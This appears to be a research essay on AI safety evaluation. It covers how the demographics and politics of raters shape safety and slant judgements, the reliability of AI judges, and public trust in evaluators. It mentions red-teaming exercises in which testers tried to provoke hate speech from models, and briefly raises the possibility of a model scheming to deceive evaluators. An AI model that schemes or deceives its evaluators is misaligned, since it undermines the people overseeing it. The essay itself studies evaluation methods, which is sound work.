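The best-known evidence comes from three datasets from projects led by Google researchers. DICES, the oldest, covers conversations with a chatbot. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, which covers images that AI models generated from written prompts. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) studied red teaming and matched some of the testers and most of the raters to the group each attack targeted.

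| | DICES (main set) | DIVE | STAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 350 conversations | 1,000 prompts with images | 8,360 conversations |
| People | 104 American raters, after exclusions | 637 raters in 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity | 225 testers and 286 raters |
| Raters per item | 104 | 20 to 30 | Two, plus a third if they differed widely |

The conversations in DICES came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. In one, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters called this reply unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. A majority of all 104 raters also called it unsafe, but a panel of only the White raters would have passed it.

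The overall pattern is much less clear than that conversation suggests. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. They found no clear effect of race once they allowed for gender, age and education. Some combinations of characteristics did seem to matter. For example, the odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were about half those for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

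These combined effects are suggestive at best. The study had only about two dozen East Asian raters of either gender, and adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation explained by its fixed factors from 28 to only 30 per cent. The paper also contradicts itself about age. Older raters called fewer conversations safe according to the text, but fewer unsafe according to the chart's caption.

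DIVE reports the probability that a randomly chosen rater from one group gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for people aged 18 to 27 compared with those aged 44 and over. The age difference was tiny but statistically significant because the sample was large.

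Those figures come from asking raters how harmful they personally found an image. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find it, the gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. Whoever writes the question can therefore remove more than half of a difference between groups while keeping the same raters.

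Small average differences between groups can still change the label on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary evaluations by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of 450 images tagged for bias, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that everyone else passed, or about one in 17. But each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so repeatedly drawing five of them is weak evidence of whether six different South Asian raters, for example, would have agreed. The researchers also chose the images because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary set.

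Five raters trained in a safety policy had judged every image in DIVE, and their majority vote missed many images, especially biased ones, that the more varied panel considered harmful. But the comparison put the trained raters at a disadvantage. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that their submitters had called unsafe and most of the trained raters had judged otherwise, and they used the higher of each panel member's two harm scores. They also didn't record the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of experience.

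In DICES, the experts were stricter than the crowd. The company's safety experts and the majority of the crowd gave different labels to 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of these, amounting to 30 per cent of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". An evaluator can't assume that replacing experts with a cross-section of the public will make a test more cautious or less cautious.

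### Matching raters and testers to the people affected

STAR tried the approach in the third row of the worked example, where the people an answer is about judge it. When testers tried to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about Black women, for example, the raters were normally Black women. The researchers also gave some conversations to raters from outside the group for comparison.

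Raters from the targeted group saw a violation in 45 per cent of cases. The figure for raters outside the group is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 30 per cent and its table gives 39. The table also gives outsiders 41 per cent for both hate speech and stereotypes, which can't average to either number. The true gap is probably nearer to 5 percentage points than to 15. The gap was clear for hate speech (50 per cent for group members against 41 for outsiders), but the gap for stereotypes (44 per cent against 41) could easily have been chance.

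The reasons raters gave are more informative than the totals. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something hateful and the model failed to challenge it, and they were more willing to accept that a disclaimer made an answer safe. Each kind of rater noticed problems that the other tended to overlook, so a panel drawn only from the targeted group would also miss some.

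The testers' backgrounds made no significant difference. Half of the attacks on each group came from its members, and these were about as successful as the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that only members of a group know how to provoke abuse of it. But Weidinger and colleagues told each tester which rule to attack, which group to target, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, so testers had little chance to draw on their own experience. Background might have mattered more if testers had been freer to choose their attacks.

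The instructions clearly affected what the testers covered, so evaluators can apparently get more tests for sexism by asking for them. In a sample of STAR's conversations, 1,013 of 3,976 fell into a cluster about bias and women. The figures were 140 of 3,767 for an earlier Anthropic exercise and 45 of 3,883 for a public red-teaming event, both of which gave testers more freedom.

STAR also handled disagreements between raters in an unusual way. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their scores were two or more points apart, a third rater read both explanations before giving another score, and the researchers kept all three. Weidinger and colleagues found that the third raters usually weighed both arguments. This is closer to what Mansbridge calls deliberation than simply counting scores, although someone still has to turn the three scores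 into a decision.

### Telling disagreement from error

A rater who calls an answer unsafe may sincerely object to it, may have misread the instructions, or may be clicking at random to get paid. Only sincere objections bear on representation, so evaluators need a way to separate them from mistakes and random clicks.

Evaluators usually filter out unreliable raters by looking for suspicious behaviour. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their original 123 raters, including people who worked implausibly fast or gave every conversation the same label. This changed the makeup of the panel. Comparing the figures before and after shows that they excluded 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Any filter can do this, even one that seems sensible, so evaluators should publish the makeup of their panels before and after filtering.

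Filtering out raters who disagree with the others unusually often is particularly risky. Homan and colleagues checked each such rater by hand before removing anyone, but an evaluator who skipped that step could easily remove the only two members of group B because their group rates differently.

Hidden repeats are a better check, because they compare raters with themselves. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of how models respond to users of different demographic groups, included eight hidden repeats in one rater's work. The rater gave exactly the same score only 54.2 per cent of the time, though 86.1 per cent of the scores were within one point. Eight repeats from one person can't show how consistent raters are in general. But if raters often change their own scores by a point, a one-point difference between two people is poor evidence that they have different values.

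Mistakes can also follow a pattern, and then they look like principled disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the labels in DICES to infer the rules that each rater seemed to follow. Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something vile, even if the chatbot responded well. The task was to judge the chatbot's last reply, so the researchers treat this as a misunderstanding. (Aroyo and colleagues describe several of their questions as being about the conversation, so the raters may not have been entirely to blame.)

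Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them. In another case, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education tended to call this reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe.

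Each of these calls for a different response. The evaluator can retrain raters who misread the task and rewrite vague instructions, but when raters understand the task and still disagree about the tea, the evaluator has to decide whose view prevails. A majority vote treats all of these disagreements as noise. Oesterling and colleagues admit that vague rules and conflicting values are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means taking a side. They also seem to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 the DICES team rejected, so some of the rules they inferred may reflect carelessness.

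They suggest adding each underrepresented group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that the evaluator flags whatever any group considers harmful. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it can only make a test stricter, so it would not help a group that thinks the majority is too quick to censor its dialect or jokes.

### Differences within groups

Even when two groups differ a lot, most of the disagreement can be within each group. In the lynching conversation, 9 of the 25 White raters and 16 of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe. That large gap accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation among the 48 ratings, and the rest is disagreement among raters of the same race. The researchers picked this conversation to show how much race can matter.

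DIVE measured the same thing by dividing the level of agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A score of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and White raters 1.06, only slightly above that level. Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39 and those aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30, the two highest values. Only these two groups and Black raters as a whole, who scored 1.12, had scores that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

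One rater therefore can't represent a group. If an evaluator adds a single young Black rater to a panel of five, that rater might hold the opinion that most young Black raters share, or might be one of the many exceptions. Several raters from the same group can show how widely its members share a view. Including several also guards against assuming that they all think alike, a known danger of descriptive representation.

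The choice of rater can change a safety result even when the raters are trained professionals. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians judged 50 answers to medical questions that lacked some of the necessary facts. One approved 52 per cent of the answers and another approved 70 per cent. If a developer had needed 60 per cent approval before release, it would have passed or failed depending on which of these two clinicians rated the answers.

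### When a different panel changes the conclusion

Disagreements about single items sometimes cancel out when an evaluator combines the ratings. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared experts' and crowdworkers' preferences between pairs of AI answers. Even on the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Yet each group's choices produced the same ranking of the six models.

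Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Changing the raters moved each model's win rate by a couple of percentage points, which matters only when two models are close. He estimates that changing the raters would reorder a ranking of six models 28 per cent of the time, ten models 86 per cent of the time and twenty models almost always. The study is by a single independent researcher and concerns preferences rather than safety, but the arithmetic applies to any score. A change of raters could move a model across a safety threshold only if its score was already near it.

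Evaluators increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheap, and then check them against human raters, so the choice of raters matters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this check and tries it on simulated raters split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. So a developer who says that human raters have validated its AI judge may mean only that the judge agrees with most of them. The paper recommends other versions of the test for researchers who want an AI judge to represent each group.

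Real AI judges are skewed too. All three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. In the medical study, four AI judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more answers than the stricter clinician did, and using several didn't help because they erred in the same direction. Automated scoring can also go wrong in particular languages, as it has in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu.

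Asking a model to imagine a varied panel is not an easy way to get one either. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model to rate images as, for example, an Asian woman over 44 would. This raised the correlation between the model's ratings and those of real people in the relevant group from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Larger and newer models may well do better, but an evaluator would need ratings from real members of each group to find out.

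### Political slant

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 assessments. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), respondents saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. They agreed even though people's politics affect where they think the middle is, so a test of political slant would seem to depend heavily on who does the judging. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. Respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to the researchers' announcement, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

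The direction of this result is quite robust because raters from both parties agree on it, which a panel from one party could not have shown. If Republicans and Democrats both place a model to the left of centre, changing their weights affects how far left it appears but cannot move it to the right.

However, the study measured perceived slant, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. All the respondents were American, and a panel in Germany or Brazil might put the political centre somewhere else. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users saw less slant. That is probably an improvement when the question is how high taxes should be, but a developer that optimised for low perceived slant could end up rewarding vague answers to factual questions.

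Companies have approached the problem by writing their own definitions of neutrality. OpenAI did so and tested its own models in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published three months after an American executive order that aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government. It paired each prompt with an example answer that it wrote to follow its own published rules for how its systems should behave, as AiNews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* explains. It then graded responses on five kinds of bias, such as belittling the user's opinion or inflaming it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, then its newest model, showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

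OpenAI found its models close to objective except on emotionally charged prompts, while American users had found its earlier models the most slanted of all. These results don't strictly conflict, because the models and questions were different. A model can be polite, avoid stating opinions and cover both sides, and still seem left-leaning to most readers. OpenAI could learn how closely its definition of objectivity matches the public's by showing the same answers to a panel of Republicans and Democrats.

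Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade how even-handed various models are. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 also graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. Using a competitor's model as a second grader is a good idea, but it checks only whether two AI systems apply Anthropic's definition of even-handedness in the same way.

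AI graders may also have a political tilt. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Anyone using such a model to audit another would need to correct for this, using human judgements to determine by how much.

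Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives are, for now, effectively left to decide the ideological direction of their models. His study shows that a large panel from both parties is practical, at least in one country.

### Results that hardly depend on the rater

Many of the tests that matter most to frontier evaluators don't use raters of this kind. An AI agent in a simulated network attack either reaches the last machine or doesn't, and capture-the-flag tasks are similarly clear-cut, so adding varied raters would waste their time.

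| What the evaluator measures | Does the score depend on who rates? | What still takes judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an agent completes a simulated network attack | Hardly | Which network to build, how many attempts to allow, how much success is acceptable |
| Whether a model answers multiple-choice biology questions correctly | Hardly, if the answer key is right | Which questions to include, which score is dangerous |
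| Whether medical advice is appropriate | Yes, even among clinicians | How cautious the advice should be |
| Whether an answer is hateful or biased | Yes, more for some items than others | Which groups to recruit and how to weight them |
| Whether an answer is politically slanted | Yes | Which country's centre to use, how to treat unpopular facts |

Some tests fall between these. An evaluator who suspects a model of scheming may have to read its reasoning and decide whether it was trying to deceive anyone or was just confused. Two careful readers could disagree, though there is little reason to expect them to divide by age or ethnicity. Their assumptions about how AI systems work seem more likely to matter, so a useful panel might include both people who expect models to scheme and people who doubt it.

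Even a test that needs no raters requires value judgements. Suppose a model completes the simulated attack in 3 of 100 attempts. Everyone can agree on the count and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. A company might call 3 per cent a low success rate, but an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the model is good for, how well the real targets are defended and who would suffer if a hospital's computers went down. The testers may know a lot about the defences, but patients have at least as good a claim to help decide how much risk they should bear.

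## Whether representation changes trust in the results

Many people who want more representative evaluators hope that representation will also make people more willing to trust the results. For example, patients who helped decide how much risk a hospital should bear might more readily believe what evaluators tell them about that risk. Trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on an evaluator, differs from trustworthiness, which is whether the evaluator deserves that trust by using sound methods and reporting honestly. Hiring more representative staff could raise trust without improving the tests, and if the tests were poor, this would do harm because more people would rely on them.

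Distrust weakens some findings more than others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes that a good evaluator flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If that evaluator reports a danger, the reader should raise the estimate to about 69 per cent. If the reader instead suspects the evaluator of alarmism and thinks it flags half of all safe models, the same warning raises the estimate only to about 31 per cent. But if the suspected alarmist clears the model, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent, almost as low as if the good evaluator had cleared it. When readers suspect an evaluator of being too close to the developer, they should discount its reassurances but still take its warnings seriously.

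An evaluator's makeup might affect these suspicions in four ways, and each makes a different prediction.

| Source of trust | Why makeup might matter | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared identity | People believe those who resemble them | Each group trusts its own members most, so a change of staff can gain one group's trust and lose another's |
| Fair procedure | People accept decisions from a process that heard all sides | A mixed panel gains trust even among people who dislike its findings |
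| Shared interests | Someone exposed to a harm has reason to look for it | Exposure to the harm and sources of income matter more than demographics |
| Perceived competence | Some backgrounds bring relevant knowledge | Varied staff gain trust only where their knowledge bears on the test |

Representation can affect perceived fairness and perceived competence in opposite ways. Adding ten members of the public to a team of virologists might make a weapons test seem fairer but make the team seem less competent.

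### Experiments on who should judge

No published experiment appears to have varied the nationality, politics or gender of the people who evaluate an AI model and then measured whether readers believed the result. The closest research on AI concerns evaluators' independence from the company. In one survey experiment with about 3,000 people, respondents rewarded companies for having their AI audited, but valued internal audits less than external ones.

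Whether users respond to evidence of an evaluation is uncertain. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and concluded that certification labels can communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns automated investment advisers, cites other research that found that AI labels had no effect. It also cites the idea of a "tipping point" above which a label no longer raises trust in a system, which would mean that labels raise trust most in the least trustworthy systems.

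The best evidence on whether the makeup of a judging body affects trust comes from content moderation, in which social media companies decide which posts to remove or label. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about contentious posts. The study randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and also randomized whether the post stayed up. Participants answered five questions about each decision, including whether they trusted the process and whether it should have the authority to decide, and their answers were combined into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

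Pan and colleagues expected the jury to do best because it was both democratic and independent of Facebook, but the experts scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. When participants compared the four processes, 41 per cent called the experts the most trustworthy and 9 per cent called them the least. For the jury, the figures were 28 and 27 per cent. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and one participant complained that a random jury of Facebook users would be too middle-aged. Few people who favoured the jury or the experts gave independence as their reason.

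Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. Moving from one end of the agreement scale to the other changed the score by about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and jury. The study also found no sign that any of the four processes made an unwelcome decision easier to accept, although with 93 participants it could easily have missed such an effect. The sample was 80 per cent White and 3 per cent Black, so it provides very little evidence about how Black users would view a panel with or without Black members. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, a later experiment with about 300 TikTok users in each of Indonesia and Pakistan, also found that agreement with the outcome had the most consistent effect.

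*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by telling respondents to assume they disagreed with the decision. The survey covered 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each respondent used a 1-to-7 scale to rate 20 hypothetical panels that would decide whether posts were harmfully misleading. The panels varied in who sat on them, their size, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed the posts.

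| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
| --- | --- |
| 30 laypeople from a nationally representative pool, who passed the test and hold discussions | 4.21 |
| Three experts in the subject, no discussion | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced laypeople, who passed the test and hold discussions | 4.15 |
| Three journalists, no discussion | 3.72 |
| Three politically balanced laypeople, no test or discussion | 3.61 |
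| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool, no test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform, no test or discussion | 3.15 |
| An algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The makeup of a panel did affect its legitimacy. Choosing three laypeople from a nationally representative pool instead of from the platform's users added about 0.3 points, and political balance added nearly 0.5. But a larger panel, the knowledge test and discussion together added another 0.8 points to the representative panel and 0.5 to the balanced one. With those features, the balanced panel had no advantage over the representative one. Increasing a panel from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference.

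These results fit the predictions about competence and fair procedure reasonably well. They don't test shared identity, because Martel and colleagues never told respondents that a panel shared their race or party. The study also didn't test the most obvious reform for AI evaluators, which is to vary the backgrounds of the experts themselves. Every expert panel had three members whose politics were unstated, so nobody knows whether respondents would have trusted a politically balanced team of experts more than an ordinary one.

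Republicans trusted expert panels less than Democrats did, but still ranked subject experts above any basic lay panel. When lay panels had all the extra features, Republicans preferred them to the best expert panels, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans also valued the knowledge test for lay panels in general. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans may object to who the experts are more than to expertise itself. That is plausible, but they didn't ask what politics respondents imagined the experts had.

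### How far content moderation resembles safety evaluation

Judging whether a post is hateful is much the same work as judging whether a chatbot's answer is hateful. Content moderators and AI raters both apply a company's policy to a short text on behalf of users who didn't choose them, and people with different values will disagree about the result. The experiments on content moderation are therefore a reasonable guide for this kind of AI evaluation.

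Studies of content moderation are a weaker guide to whether people would trust tests for hacking or biological weapons. Anyone can read a Facebook post and form an opinion, but hardly anyone can tell whether a model's advice about a virus would work. People may therefore have no preferred result, and who carried out the test might matter more to them than it did to Pan's participants. They probably also want experts even more when the subject is virology. A moderator's decision also takes effect directly, while an evaluator usually only reports to the developer or government that decides.

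Election audits are closer to AI safety evaluations in some respects, because they are technical checks on something voters can't inspect for themselves, although voters do care who won. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans and found that an audit's findings affect confidence much less than how officials conduct it, unless the audit uncovers exceptionally large errors. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but the two teams varied different things. A few more or fewer mistakes in an audit usually don't change the winner, whereas a moderator's decision either matches a participant's wishes or doesn't. Good procedure might likewise increase trust in routine evaluation results but do much less for a result that would stop a popular model's release.

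### Whom people say they trust

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to test AI. In a Gallup poll that evidently allowed more than one answer, 72 per cent said independent experts should run safety tests, compared with 48 per cent for the government and 37 per cent for each company. These answers fit the high ratings for experts in the moderation studies, but the poll can't show whether people were responding to the experts' independence or their expertise. It also can't show whether they would still consider an expert independent after learning who paid for the work.

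Other polls cover control over AI more generally. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found that Americans' top choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a type of institution, more than half wanted either a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who thought monitoring more important were more likely to choose the multinational one, though respondents on average also cared a lot about American leadership in AI. These answers bear only indirectly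 on evaluators, because operating a model is a different job from testing it.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts how well the people who design AI, rather than those who evaluate it, take different groups' perspectives into account (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Among the experts, 75 per cent thought designers took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 per cent said the same for women's. About three-quarters said so for White adults' perspectives and half for Asian adults', with lower figures for Black and Hispanic adults. Among the general public, four in ten thought designers took White adults' views into account well, and a quarter or fewer thought so for each of the other groups. About four in ten or more of the public weren't sure.

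A sense of exclusion was not enough to make the experts distrust AI. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Female experts were much less optimistic than male ones (36 per cent against 63), as one would expect if people trust a technology less when people like them have little say in it. But women may also work in different parts of the field or worry about different harms. McClain and colleagues found the experts through 21 conferences and did not weight their answers, so the figures describe the people who replied and not the whole profession.

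Nobody has shown that adding evaluators from a country raises trust there. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that trust in AI falters when its design and governance leave out people outside the rich world, and cites a 2021 poll in which distrust was highest in lower-income countries. But those countries also differ from richer ones in education, internet access and experience of foreign companies, any of which could explain the pattern.

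Nationality seems to affect trust in regulators, at least through people's feelings about particular countries. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with the highest figure in India and the lowest in Greece. Trust in the United States to regulate AI depended heavily on what people thought of the country. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57 per cent of people in Turkey with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Almost all the leading evaluators are in the United States and Britain, so some foreign readers may discount their reports for reasons unrelated to the tests. Having a Turkish member of staff might help a little, but Turks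 who distrust the United States might still see the organisation as American.

Enthusiasm for AI also affects trust. In Brazil, 58 per cent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 per cent of those who were mainly concerned. Evaluators may therefore find it hardest to gain the trust of worried people, who most want evaluations.

People can also want independent oversight while doubting that their government will provide it. TechRound reports that in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84 per cent feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

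Democrats and Republicans support outside testing of AI almost equally. In June 2026, 91 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of Republicans supported independent review of the most powerful models, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Trust in the government to regulate AI is more partisan. Pew found in 2025 that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the American government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, as IT-Online reports. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may reflect opinions of him as much as opinions of regulation.

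### Political fights over American evaluators

The Biden administration created the US institute for testing AI as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its new remit emphasised demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also included looking for hidden foreign influence in rival countries' models and helping to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

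The old institute had also worked on hacking and biological risks, so the new name didn't necessarily change the quality of those tests, but it could have changed who believed them. A Democrat might reasonably wonder whether an agency charged with defending American companies would be blunt about an American model, while a Republican who thought "safety" meant censorship might trust the agency more. No poll appears to have compared trust in the institute before and after the change. In an experiment on American food policy, making an agency more dependent on the president lowered trust among supporters of the other party. If AI is similar, protecting CAISI's leaders from political dismissal might raise trust more than changing the mix of its staff.

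The July 2025 order against "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Someone who rejects that description will not be reassured when an agency under the same president finds a model neutral. A bipartisan panel could test for political slant more convincingly, but it would need a definition of neutrality that both parties accept.

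Critics have also objected to evaluators' personal connections. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began. The staff feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano was still appointed. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, later argued that organisations funded by effective altruists were exaggerating AI's dangers to bring about heavy regulation.

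Critics on the left more often say that evaluators serve the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits risk entrenching those companies' power. On this view, a developer that decides what outsiders can examine easily gains a reputation for openness, and public attention shifts from whether the company should build the system to whether the system passed a test.

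People who think evaluators are alarmists will probably discount their warnings more than their reassurances, and people who think evaluators belong to the industry will probably do the reverse. If an evaluator faces both complaints, each group could believe only the results that suit it.

Evaluators can answer the charge that they serve industry better than the charge that they are alarmist. METR refuses money from AI companies and publishes a list of many of its supporters, but that doesn't reassure critics who object to those supporters. Findings that go against an evaluator's reputation are more persuasive. In July 2025, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. An organisation that wanted only to spread fear of rapid progress would be unlikely to publicise that result. One such study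 doesn't prove that METR is impartial, but a long record of publishing both alarming and reassuring results would be good evidence that its conclusions depend on its data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that mostly private organisations do the audits while public authorities set and enforce the rules. This would prevent any one institution from controlling oversight, so a new president could not change every evaluator's priorities at once. However, a conservative who distrusts effective altruism would have little more reason to trust five private auditors than one if all five relied on the same donors and hired from the same pool of people.

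In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government were in a highly political public dispute over the safety of a new Anthropic model. Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if companies and the government disagree about safety, similar shares of both parties chose the government (53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans).

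### Whether to balance evaluators by party

One response to these disputes is to recruit evaluators from both parties. A conservative security researcher might notice an assumption that liberal colleagues share, for instance about which questions a model should refuse to answer. Conservatives might also find a warning more credible if people with no sympathy for heavy regulation signed it. This follows from the earlier arithmetic, since readers should take an alarm more seriously when they think the evaluator is reluctant to raise false ones. The same reasoning favours including people who expect AI progress to be slow, whatever their party.

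The usual objection is that partisan balance makes findings look partisan. If an evaluator announces that its team has four Republicans and four Democrats, readers may conclude that politics affects its count of successful hacking attempts. Journalists might report how each side voted, and a four-to-four split would look like a political dispute even if the members disagreed over statistics. The Federal Election Commission's structure creates this problem. At most three of its six members can belong to one party, most actions need four votes, and it often deadlocks along party lines.

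Martel and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that political balance always backfires. Their respondents rated small, politically balanced panels above other small lay panels, so mentioning politics didn't reduce legitimacy on average. But Americans already saw moderating misinformation as partisan, and balance may have reassured them about a conflict they already had in mind. Tests for biological weapons are not yet a partisan subject, and making them one could weaken the near-agreement on independent review.

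Balance also raises practical problems. Evaluators would have to ask staff about their politics, and people could change their registration to get a job. About a third of the participants in Pan's study called themselves independents, and a rule that counted only the two main parties would leave them out. A rule could also encourage members to see themselves as party delegates. If half of a team thought a model dangerous and half did not, they might compromise by calling it moderately dangerous, which could be less accurate than either view.

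The case for party balance, like the case for other kinds of variety among evaluators, is strongest when the dispute is about values, such as what counts as political neutrality or how much risk justifies delaying a release. For technical work such as counting successful attacks, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a better model than the Federal Election Commission, because the law requires the CBO to hire staff for their fitness for the job, regardless of party.

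Evaluators can also involve political opponents without seeking proportional representation. Before testing a model, they could ask critics from each camp to write down which results would change their minds, then use the answers to choose the tests and thresholds. A critic who had agreed in advance that ten successful attacks out of a hundred would be alarming would find it awkward to dismiss a result of twelve. This addresses the suspicion that evaluators pick their standards after seeing the data, and it works for disputes between AI optimists and pessimists as well as between political parties.

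Party balance would do little to increase trust among readers abroad. A user in Lagos or Ankara who distrusts American institutions has no obvious reason to feel represented by a Berkeley team that includes both Republicans and Democrats.

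## Taking part and having control in international testing

People outside Britain and the United States might have more reason to trust a safety test if an institute from their own country helped run it. An international network of state AI institutes has tried something close to this. Its ten members, from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, held three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Kenya was the only African member, and India had no institute in the network. The exercises were meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models, and their reports describe in some detail how the institutes divided the work.

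### Who did what in the three exercises

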